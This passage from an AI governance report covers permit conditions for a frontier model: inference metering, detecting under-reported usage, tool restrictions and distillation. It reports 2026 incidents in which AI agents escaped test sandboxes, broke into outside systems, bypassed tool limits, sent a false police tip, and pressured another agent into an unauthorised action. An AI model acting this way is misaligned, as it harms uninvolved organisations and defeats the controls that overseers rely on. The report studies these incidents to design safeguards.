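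Inspectors can meter only the sites they know about. Scher and colleagues would look for the rest by tracking chip sales, requiring owners to report, and using intelligence services, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. A more ambitious proposal is hardware that would certify what a chip computes without revealing secrets. The UN board found experts deeply divided on whether that could work between rival states. Optimists expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

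### Where there is no meter

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without an account, a bill or a log. Software that splits one model among many people's computers makes the inference even harder to detect. Ansari concludes that only controls on the chips can cover this use, and they would probably miss someone with a few ordinary machines.

A private cluster is easier to find because it needs many chips and a lot of power. But inspectors have to rely on the owner's own logs unless the owner installed attested counters before the inspection.

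The most important gap in metering may be the developer's own use, since AI could speed up AI research there. Staff do not receive invoices, and outsiders cannot send test requests to an internal system. Ansari's survey is of little help because he marks 45 of his 60 ratings for developers as "not applicable".

A permit can require staff to use the same metered interface as customers, but training software may generate text without going through that interface, so the permit should also require a counter in the program that runs the model on the chips. Legal protection for whistleblowers, which the UN board suggested, may be the best available check on deliberate concealment, since some employees would know which machines are missing from the official count.

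### Privacy and detail in the logs

Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to surveillance of communications. It is unsettled whether European and American privacy law would allow such monitoring in the detail that enforcement needs. OpenAI normally keeps the prompts and answers from its API for 30 days to investigate abuse. For GPT-6 Astra, it offers approved customers "Zero Data Retention", which would leave an auditor nothing to recompute later.

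An aggregate cap requires very little private information, because totals by hour, site and model are enough. A per-task cap requires more, since the holder has to recognise related requests. Recomputation is the most intrusive check, because the auditor needs the exact text that users, such as patients or company lawyers, typed.

The operator could keep every request's numerical fields for a year and the text of a small random sample for 30 days. Auditors would recompute the sample on the operator's premises and take away only the results. Recomputing one request in 10,000 would add only about 0.01% to the operator's computation. For customers with zero retention, the auditor would have to rely on the numerical fields and its own test requests. This would be a weaker check on some of the most sensitive users, but that seems acceptable to let hospitals and law firms keep their information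 confidential.

### An operator that reports a tenth of its tokens

Suppose Model A processes 10^14 tokens in 30 days. That takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the monthly limit. The operator reports 10^13 tokens, which would use a fifth of the limit.

The table compares the values an inspector would expect from the report with the actual values. It assumes that H100 chips average a quarter of their rated speed, rent for $2.50 an hour and draw 1.3 kilowatts each, including cooling. It also assumes that customers buy half of the tokens at $1 per million and that the operator hides requests by deleting whole records at random.

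| Independent reading | Expected from the report | Found | Would it reveal hidden internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy H100 chips | 3,100 | 31,000 | Yes |
| Average power | 4 megawatts | 40 megawatts | Yes |
| Chip rental for the month | $5.6 million | $56 million | Yes, if the operator rents |
| Revenue from tokens | $5 million | $50 million | No |
| Test requests in the log | 100 of 100 | About 10 of 100 | No |
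| Recomputed sample of the log | All match | All match | No |

The operator might say that most of the chips were spare capacity, but idle chips would draw far less power. If it said instead that they were training another model, it would have to account under its training limit for about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in a month, almost twice what Model A took to train.

Smaller lies are harder to catch. If the operator reported 90% of its tokens, the same chips would appear to average 22.5% of their rated speed instead of 25%, a difference that ordinary changes in demand could explain. Test requests would still work, since sending 29 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing from the operator's reports.

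But if the missing 10% were all internal research, the test requests would not detect it, and the chip and power readings would be too imprecise to show it. The hidden work would average 7.7 × 10^17 FLOP per second, nearly eight times the operator's whole internal allowance. Enforcing the internal limit therefore requires attested counters on every chip that can run the model. Until those are available, the regulator would have to station inspectors on site.

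## Restricting which tools a model may use

A model can do serious harm through a tool while using almost no computation. Model A could write a payment instruction or an order for chemicals in 200 tokens, which takes 4 × 10^13 FLOP, and neither of its inference caps would prevent this. To limit what the model does in the world, a permit must include conditions on its tools.

### From the model's request to the action

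A language model only writes text, so other software has to carry out any action it asks for. A tool call usually works like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model the user's instructions and a list of available tools. Each entry describes what the tool does and which details, called arguments, it needs.
2. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as the name of a payment tool with an amount and a payee.
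3. The scaffold reads the request and determines whether to carry it out.
4. If so, it adds any password or key the tool needs and contacts the outside service, which acts.
5. The scaffold passes the result back to the model as text, and the model continues with the task.

A permit can require a control at any of these steps. The holder can leave a tool off the list, train the model not to ask for it, check each request, withhold the key, or block the network connection. The outside service, such as a bank, can also refuse the request.

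Ansari concludes that retraining a model can remove the controls built into it, but controls on the platform around it can survive. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one such platform control, a classifier that watches models during tests. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

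The holder can make such checks only where it runs the scaffold. Many customers run their own, in which case the holder sends back the model's tool call and the customer's computer carries it out.

### How limits held in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 involved models that acted on real computer systems during tests or internal work. In some of them, no technical limit on the model's access was in place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases from hacking evaluations that one outside partner built. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Three of the cases involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

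AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access when testing its hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

OpenAI had switched off its models' internet access, but during hacking evaluations in July the models got round the isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They obtained limited private data and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A team at OpenAI had seen forbidden internet access in late May, but the company did not yet understand what it meant. OpenAI rebuilt the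 affected service in early July after an outage, and the models were back on the internet by 8 July. A security alert exposed their activity on 19 July.

This is the clearest failure of a limit that was in force. OpenAI responded by quarantining the main model's weights and delaying training runs. It is also restricting internet access further and building more isolated sandboxes, the closed computing environments in which a model's code runs.

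Most attempts to get around the tool limit came during tasks that the models could not do. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another on an unauthorised message board. The agents mainly responsible had also used extremely large amounts of reasoning. A per-task cap on reasoning would therefore support a limit on tools, because it would stop a model that has run out of legitimate things to try.

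On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government statistics portal and retrieved non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It also created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. The Australian government has since set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review.

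On 9 October Anthropic reported a milder group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026).

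Anthropic then cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The company evidently decided that evaluations could do without a tool it could not reliably supervise. The cut does not show that the classifier installed in August failed, since the Philadelphia tip came before the classifier.

In the hacking evaluations and the Medicare case, the models ran without some or all of the safeguards that companies put on public versions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that its production guardrails would have detected the July activity as unsafe, though this is the company's own judgement, made with hindsight. Still, the incidents are much stronger evidence about internal use and testing than about public products, and a permit that covered only public products would have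 missed nearly all of them.

### Choosing the form of the limit

A list of forbidden tools is short and lets customers connect anything else, but it goes out of date as soon as someone builds a tool that the regulator did not foresee. A list of permitted tools avoids this problem, but every new calendar or spreadsheet then needs approval. The permitted list is safer for a model that could do serious harm. Anthropic uses the same principle for its computing clusters, which block all outgoing traffic by default.

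A permitted tool can give a model more access than its name suggests. OpenAI's isolated models could install software through an internal service, and they used that service's own connection to reach the internet. A permit should therefore specify what each tool may connect to.

Limits on a tool's arguments are narrower than limits on which tools a model may use. A web tool might open only listed sites, and a payment tool might pay only listed companies. The scaffold can enforce these limits by comparing each request with the list, without judging the user's intentions.

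Credentials can limit what a model does with a tool and for how long. For example, a key might let the model read a calendar but not change it, and might expire after an hour. Anthropic asks outside testers to keep the keys to its API outside the environment where the model works. But a permit holder can limit only the keys it issues, and in July OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face credentials that were already exposed on the internet.

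Spending limits, like token caps, need to apply to the total across all sub-agents. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the model, Fable 5's successor, as able to coordinate more than a thousand sub-agents. If each could spend $200, a single task could cost more than $200,000.

Requiring a person's approval works only for rare actions. If a million agents each asked for ten approvals a day, and each approval took 30 seconds, the permit holder would need about 10,400 people working eight-hour shifts. Customers can approve their own purchases, but people who see many requests start approving them with little scrutiny. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some genuine warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

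The approval also has to come from a person. In July one of OpenAI's agents paused over an action it had described as unauthorised. Another agent then gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. An approval system should use a channel that no agent can write to, and show the approver the exact request instead of the model's summary.

A tool that can only read pages would have prevented the false police tip, because it cannot submit a form. Reading and acting are harder to separate on a live network, since a request to read a page also sends information to the site, and some sites change their records in response. The Medicare agent wrote a file even though its task was research. The dependable way to make web access read-only is to give the model saved copies of pages that the permit holder's software has fetched in advance.

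### Applying the limits to six tools

A permit could limit a model's internet access to saved pages, which are enough for most research but not for news or current prices. A second level could let the model read live sites listed in the permit. Sending forms, messages or files should need separate permission, because these actions affect people who have no contract with the permit holder and may never find out that a model contacted them.

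A code execution tool keeps most of its benefit for programmers if it runs in a sealed sandbox. The permit holder can install common software packages beforehand, so the sandbox doesn't need to connect to a download service. The holder should keep access keys out of the sandbox and erase it after each task.

Banks and card companies can enforce a limit on the model's payments even if the permit holder's software fails. For example, the customer could give the model a low-balance card that works only with chosen sellers. Mistaken payments are usually easier to reverse than the other actions considered here, so payment tools can have looser conditions.

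A model can write a DNA sequence as text, but a company has to make the synthetic DNA. The permit could let Model A prepare an order but require a named scientist to submit it through the laboratory's account, to a supplier that screens both the sequence and the customer. A user could still get a dangerous design from the model and order it personally, and preventing that requires limiting the model's answers.

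**Laboratory equipment.** Anthropic has opened a research preview of a Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for agents that operate physical devices, to some research laboratories and manufacturers. Models may quickly get better at controlling machines. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics test, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. A laboratory can add limits that no software can change, such as a locked chemical store or a switch that cuts the power. An operator who has approved a procedure should also be present to stop it if necessary.

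**Training runs.** A model that can start training runs could improve its successor, and Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 for machine-learning experiments in which the model repeatedly tries a change and measures the result. A limit in FLOP works for this tool. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, a run of 10^21 FLOP takes eight chips about three and a half days and costs about $1,700. A run of that size is large enough for many experiments. Ten such runs would total 10^22 FLOP, which is the level at which the MIRI draft begins to monitor training and a thousandth of what Model A took to train.

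### Access tiers

AI companies already vary what a model will do depending on who uses it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a base model, but Mythos drops Fable's safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity for a small group of partners, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The latest public version, Fable 5.2, is open to subscribers and developers. If its safeguards flag a question about hacking, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, normally answers instead. Opus 5 answers flagged questions about biology. Developers who use the API have to set up this switch between models themselves.

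Security teams can apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to use advanced hacking abilities on Mythos 5.2 and several other models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Life-science researchers have a similar programme. Fable customers must, by default, let Anthropic keep data for 30 days for safety monitoring. The company is preparing a system that would monitor text stored on customers' own computers. Until it is ready, some eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without data retention.

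OpenAI also separates general from restricted access, as in its limited first release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic's published comparison of hacking ability lists a specialised OpenAI model, GPT-6 Cyber, instead of the general GPT-6 Astra. Approved GPT-6 Astra customers can opt for zero retention, so the customers OpenAI has checked most closely may leave the least evidence.

These tiers mainly control which subjects a model will help with. They do not determine which tools it can use, so a Fable customer can still connect a browser, a code runner and a company's email. A Mythos partner can use more dangerous abilities through the same tools. At the end of August, Anthropic was still developing isolation and monitoring rules for Mythos partners, although it had already asked outside testers to adopt such rules. A permit should require customers who gain a restricted ability to accept tighter conditions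 on tools.

### Ways around a tool list

A code runner with an open network connection can replace most other tools. A program can fetch web pages, send email, and place and pay for orders, so banning a "payment tool" does little if the model can write a program that contacts the bank. The permit therefore has to control which network connections and access keys the code runner can use.

Code running in a sealed sandbox can still train a model if the sandbox has AI chips. A hundred sandboxes with one chip each could together perform about 10^23 FLOP of training in a month, ten times the total suggested above, without calling a training tool. Their chip time should count towards the training limit.

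Customers can also connect tools themselves. The holder sees the description supplied by the customer, who might describe a DNA-ordering program as "office supplies". A customer can avoid tool calls by asking for plain text and writing a short program to act on it. Checking customers' identities helps, but Ansari notes that this is harder for inference than for training, because API requests are small, numerous and often generated by software. For tools outside the holder's control, checks by the DNA supplier, the bank or the laboratory are more reliable.

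The limits also take abilities away from people who defend computer systems, who need the same skills as attackers. The programmer Simon Willison, writing about defenders, thinks the Hugging Face incident made the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms software security. Safeguards can also flag harmless work. Anthropic has changed Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false positives substantially.

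The loss is small in some fields. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. For hacking tests, Anthropic publishes only the Mythos score, so the loss for a defender who has to use Fable is unclear. It is probably much larger, because the safeguards block hacking.

Defenders rarely need access to the whole internet. Someone testing a hospital's network needs the hospital's consent and a connection to that network, which a permit can allow by naming the target. Having to name each target slows the work in an emergency, when a security team may need to examine an unfamiliar system within hours. The holder could approve regular security teams in advance and add targets as needed.

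### A clause for Model A

The table lists the starting conditions. As in the per-task cap, a "named project" is one for which the permit holder has verified the customer and the purpose.

| Tool | Allowed without separate approval | What needs approval, and from whom |
|---|---|---|
| Web access | Saved pages; reading listed live sites | Each form, message or file sent to a live site: the customer |
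| Code runner | A sealed sandbox with no keys | Connection to a named system, within a named project: the holder, with the system owner's written consent |
| Payments | Up to $200 per task, to sellers the customer has listed | Each larger or unlisted payment: the customer |
| Synthetic DNA | Preparing a draft order | Each order: a named scientist, who submits it to a supplier that screens orders |
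| Laboratory equipment | Reading instruments and running simulations | Each procedure: a trained operator, who stays able to stop it |
| Training runs | Up to 10^21 FLOP per run and 10^22 in any 30 days, for each customer and for the holder | Anything larger: a named manager at the holder |
| Customer's own files and calendar | Reading | Each change or deletion: the customer, who may approve a group of changes together |
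| Any other tool | Nothing | Adding the tool to this table: the authority |

1. The holder shall let Model A use only the tools in the table, on the conditions given there. What a tool can reach determines which rows apply, whatever its name and whoever connects it.
2. The holder shall enforce the conditions through controls that Model A cannot change. Instructions to the model are not enough. Where a customer runs the scaffold, the holder shall require the same controls by contract and suspend customers who remove them.
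3. All agents that work on one task share its limits.
4. An approval is valid only if a person has seen the exact action. No AI system may give approval, and silence counts as refusal.
5. The conditions apply to the holder's own staff and to tests. If a test removes other safeguards, the holder shall run it in a sandbox with no outside connection, and check the sandbox before each series of runs. The authority may approve exceptions.
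6. The holder shall record the time, tool, destination and approver of each request for one year, and use software to review the records every week.
7. Within 72 hours of finding an action outside these conditions, the holder shall inform the authority and a security contact at every organisation affected.

The approval required for each message or form burdens ordinary users more than any other condition. An agent that answers a shop's customers might send thousands of messages a day, so the shop would have to ask the authority for an exception, listed as a separate row in the table. Granting one seems fair, since the recipients have already contacted the shop.

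Paragraph 6 requires a year of records because companies have found these incidents late. OpenAI documented the Medicare breach up to 54 days after it happened, so a 30-day log might no longer have contained the evidence. Anthropic discovered in August that a model had entered another organisation's systems in January. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the case. A later search covered 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Anthropic then had Claude review.

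Paragraph 7 covers tests because other rules may exempt them. The AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced, would require reports of certain serious events only when they occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The July break-in happened during an evaluation, so under that wording OpenAI could have argued it had no duty to report it.

The paragraph asks for a security contact because an email to a general address can go unread. OpenAI sent its Medicare warning to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

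## Estimating how much capability passes through outputs

The compute caps and tool limits set for Model A bind only the company that runs it. If someone trains another model (a "student") on Model A's outputs, the student's owner can run it for as long as they like, with any tools. Before banning such training, a regulator should estimate how much ability a student gains from the outputs, and how much of that ability it could have gained from another teacher model.

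### What the student trains on

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. In the original form of distillation, the developer trains the student to match the teacher's whole list of probabilities at each step. The list holds more information than the chosen token because it shows which alternatives were nearly as likely. But Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that APIs do not reveal enough of the list for customers to use this method. Outsiders therefore train the student to predict the teacher's text. A permit holder can use either method with its own model.

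Finished answers are the easiest text to collect, but they give the student model only the result. A reasoning trace, the text a model writes while it works on a problem, also includes the steps. Major providers now hide the full trace or show only a summary. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek obtained reasoning despite this by asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind a completed answer. A record of tool use contains each of the teacher model's commands and its result, so the student can learn when to inspect a file or run a test.

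A teacher model can also grade a student's attempts at a problem, and reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever led to the better ones. None of the teacher's text has to enter the student's training data. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude this way. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert doubts that the practice adds much, because grading is messy and the strongest models are too expensive to use for it at scale.

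Developers also use distillation heavily on their own models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes a method that most frontier laboratories adopted in 2026. They train several specialist models by reinforcement learning, then combine the specialists' skills in one student model.

### From copied style to copied reasoning

Early results suggested that a ban on training on model outputs would hold back very little capability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, but the models did no better on tests of knowledge and programming than before the training. They had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. For example, when ChatGPT answered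 with a list, the share of cases in which the model also did so rose from 13% before the training to 81% after it.

Imitation worked better when the training data matched the task. On a test of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before imitation training and 15 after training on general conversations. It scored 27 after training on about 6,000 questions and answers of the same type as the test, compared with 31 for ChatGPT.

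By 2025 small datasets could transfer much more capability. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, rose from 26.7% to 50%, or from 8 problems to 15. When made to reason for longer, it reached 56.7%, close to Gemini's 60%. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which would cost about $17 at $2.50 per chip per hour. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to train a student of the same size from its own model R1. The student scored 72.6% on the same test, and R1 scored 79.8%.

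These results are compatible with the 2023 paper's argument that this kind of training mainly draws out knowledge a model already has. The 2025 student models started from stronger base models and were trained on the teacher's reasoning. Only 54% of the 1,000 traces in *s1* ended in a correct answer, so the student probably learned how to approach problems more than it learned the answers.

A student model might also have learned to reason without a teacher. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) collects two comparisons of small distilled models with similar ones trained only by reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's comparison, the distilled model averaged 71.55 and the one trained only by reinforcement learning averaged 58.45. In the French company Mistral's, the scores were 60.71 and 58.91, in the same order. Large models seem to need a teacher less. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that reinforcement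 learning alone raised a 671-billion-parameter model from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME.

### Stronger models can be worse teachers

The best studies of 2026 concern agents. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 100,000 records of tool use. Its average score on seven benchmarks rose from 22.8% to 44.8%. Its score rose from 29.1% to 54.0% on software repairs and from 6.8% to 47.8% on a test of medical record-keeping, but only from 28.9% to 32.4% on a multi-language programming test. Extra attempts at the same tasks stopped helping somewhere above 30,000 records, but rewritten versions of the tasks continued to help, so a distiller needs varied tasks as well as a good teacher.

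The researchers also compared five teachers by training an 8-billion-parameter student on 10,000 records from each. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest model on these benchmarks, but its student scored lowest, averaging 11.9%. The student of GLM 4.7, an older Chinese model with public weights, averaged 18.2%.

In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), Yang, Tao and colleagues found the same pattern with 8,100 records per teacher. The scores are for command-line work.

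| Teacher | Teacher's own score | 8-billion-parameter student | 32-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Opus solved tasks in about half as many steps as DeepSeek-V3.2 and seldom looked at a file before changing it, but its records were hard to learn from. When the researchers removed the inspection steps from what the DeepSeek-trained student learned to imitate, the larger student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. That student even scored slightly higher after training on 2,500 failed DeepSeek attempts than after training on 8,100 successful ones from Opus.

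The comparison probably understates what Opus could teach. Yang and colleagues used only tasks that all four teachers had solved, which leaves out the hard tasks where a stronger teacher could teach the most. The American models' hidden reasoning may also have made their records less useful for training. Hiding reasoning gives only partial protection, since Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found in *The Distillation Game* that students still gained some mathematical ability from the reasoning summaries that commercial models show.

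A ban on training on Model A's outputs would withhold only the abilities that other teacher models cannot supply, and many models can teach ordinary agent work. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) uses about 430,000 records of programming, search and office work, most of them from GLM-5.2, whose weights are public. The ban would matter most for abilities in which Model A is well ahead of every public model. Lambert likewise thinks distillation helps most when a developer enters a new field, such as research physics, where the American laboratories lead.

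### What students fail to learn

A student model can be too small to learn what its teacher does. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher was a 1.7-billion-parameter model inside a scaffold that called it between 3 and 85 times per problem. More calls almost always improved the teacher but had no clear effect on a student of the same size, and neither longer training nor a better mix of data closed the gap. A 4-billion-parameter student did overtake the teacher. This partly answers the question Ord left open, whether training can make the gains from extra inference permanent in a language model. In this experiment it could, if the student was large enough.

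The method of distillation also limits how much a student gains. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tested a version in which the student writes its own attempts and the teacher corrects them token by token. At most an eighth of the student's improvement came from problems it had never solved in repeated attempts. Mostly, it became more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. By contrast, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter student trained on R1's traces solved problems its base model could not. The likely explanation is that complete traces show a student solutions it would never have written itself.

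A model trained on other models' outputs may lose little of their capability on a narrow task. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) combined five frontier models to predict which parts of a document hold readers' attention, then trained an 8-billion-parameter student on their scores for 10,000 documents. The student's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of the best single frontier model and only slightly worse than that of the five combined. Collecting the scores took 50,000 requests to the teachers, few enough to look like ordinary business use.

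### Whether safeguards carry over

Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, but it cites no test. The one direct measurement here, from 2023, suggests otherwise. Gudibande and colleagues found that student models wrote less toxic text as they were trained on more ChatGPT answers, because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did.

Those student models were trained on unfiltered conversations, including refusals. A developer who wants the ability without the restraint can delete the refusals before training. Training on a model's outputs also cannot transfer safeguards outside the model, such as the software that passes flagged questions from Fable 5.2 to a weaker model. That software limits what a distiller can collect on hacking, but it doesn't restrict general programming skill, which is much of what a hacker needs.

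DeepSeek's own tests show how much a model's safety can depend on outside software. When the company used jailbreaks, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time on its own and 4.3% of the time with an external filter, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them 26.2% of the time. These results are evidence about inherited safeguards only if R1 learned a great deal from American models, which DeepSeek's critics assert but DeepSeek does not concede in its paper. A regulator should assume that a student model has no safeguards until someone has tested it.

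### How much Chinese developers gained

The strongest claim comes from the NSA, CISA and FBI, whose *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls distillation the "core" of AI development at DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says distillation significantly shortened these companies' development times and cut their costs. Anthropic, which in February accused three of them of collecting 16 million exchanges with Claude, says their advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Just Security similarly says that China's apparent gains in efficiency did not rest on engineering alone.

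The agencies publish no measurement of the gain, and some of their dates conflict with the models' release dates. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, both long after the original R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or may hold evidence they cannot publish, but the public document doesn't establish that distillation was the core of how DeepSeek trained them.

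Lambert, the best-known sceptic, assesses the same events company by company. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges, which he considers negligible for a model of that size. Moonshot had 3.4 million and MiniMax 13 million. He estimates that, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, those two collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve the later stages of training meaningfully. The equivalent dataset for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had 20 billion tokens.

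He mainly argues that the benefit is shrinking. Distilled text gives a model its first examples of how to reason or use tools, but the model must then generate its own attempts during a long period of reinforcement learning. As that later stage grows, the first examples contribute less to the final result. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly describes distillation as a very good start for reasoning but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing distillation would be a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories that lack a large technology company's data.

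Some initial distillation can still be indispensable. When Raoof and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to an untrained 8-billion-parameter model, its average score on three benchmarks rose from 2.7% to 3.6%. When they distilled into the model first, the same training raised its score from 15.1% to 21.7%. But the teacher was GLM 4.7, a Chinese model, so a developer could do this initial distillation without any American model.

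DeepSeek says it trained V3's base model only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add OpenAI's outputs in the final phase. It also acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. That base model was the starting point for R1's success with reinforcement learning alone.

None of these sources is neutral. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the accusations to argue for export controls, while Lambert builds open models using synthetic data from other people's models. The public evidence better supports Lambert's reading. Distillation probably saved the Chinese companies time, MiniMax more than DeepSeek, but nobody has shown that they could not have managed without it.

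### What evidence would separate the two views

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. A regulator needs to know how much capability a company would lose if it had to replace American outputs. A company can use those outputs throughout its training, as the agencies claim, and still lose little by switching to outputs from GLM-5.2.

The most direct test would be to train the same base model three times: with the American outputs, with outputs from an open model, and with neither. All three would then get the same reinforcement learning. The agencies would be right about what matters for a ban if the first model finished far ahead of the second, and Lambert would be right if the gap closed during reinforcement learning. Only a company with a large budget could run this test at full size, and the studies of 8- and 32-billion-parameter students are weak evidence about models many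 times larger.

Training records would also help by showing what share of the text came from American models, and when and at which stage the company used it. The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, while Lambert thinks Fable came out too late to have had an effect. Customers first had access to Fable in June 2026, so dated records would settle the disagreement.

Outsiders without access to the companies can test how much they depend on distillation by watching what happens when a provider blocks them. If distillation is the core of their work, their next models should fall further behind, especially in fields where no open model is a good teacher. If Interconnected is right, the independent laboratories should slow down for a while and Alibaba hardly at all. The test is less reliable when companies can get around the block, and resellers have so far found ways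 to do that.

The dispute concerns outsiders who see only text, so it is of little help in judging what a permit holder gains when it trains a successor to its own model. The holder has the hidden reasoning and the full token probabilities, and nobody limits its requests. Lambert attributes much of an earlier Claude Sonnet's lead over the larger Opus to good distillation inside Anthropic. A ban on training on model outputs may therefore hold back the permit holder more than its foreign rivals.

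### The arithmetic for Model A

Suppose a distiller collects 16 million exchanges from Model A, each with 2,000 output tokens, for a total of 3.2 × 10^10 tokens. Generating them takes 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 64 seconds of compute at Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP per second.

The length of an exchange is the weakest assumption, so the table also uses the top of Lambert's range. The table's first two rows use the number of examples in *s1* and in Raoof and colleagues' dataset, with assumed lengths. The last column uses the total inference clause's limit of 10^17 FLOP per second on the holder's internal work.

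| Data collected from Model A | Tokens | Time at 10^20 FLOP per second | Time at 10^17 FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens | 10^7 | 0.02 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 100,000 tool-use records of 100,000 tokens | 10^10 | 20 seconds | 5.6 hours |
| 16 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens | 3.2 × 10^10 | 64 seconds | 18 hours |
| 16 million exchanges of 25,000 tokens | 4 × 10^11 | 13 minutes | 9 days |

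Counting the prompts as well would not change the conclusion. If Model A processed three prompt tokens for every token it generated, the 64 seconds would become about four minutes.

An aggregate cap could stop the third collection only if it were extremely low. A cap of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second would make the collection's 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP take a month if the distiller used all the permitted compute. That is enough compute to run about 250 copies of Model A, or to serve 107,000 users at 10,000 tokens a day each.

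The per-task cap would not help much either. The campaigns that Anthropic reported used about 24,000 accounts. Spread evenly over those accounts, the 3.2 × 10^10 tokens come to 1.3 million each, less than half the 3 million that the clause for Model A allows per task. The cap would have no effect unless the holder linked the accounts.

At $1 per million tokens, the outputs would cost $32,000, compared with about $17 million to train Model A, so cost is no obstacle. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on them once would take about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the level at which monitoring would begin even under the MIRI draft. A limit on training compute would therefore not cover the student either.

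## Writing a rule on training with model outputs

Limits on compute would not cover a student model trained on Model A's outputs, so the permit needs a rule about outputs. AI companies have had such rules in their contracts for years. Those contracts are the obvious place to start, although the companies wrote them for a different purpose.

### What the companies' contracts forbid

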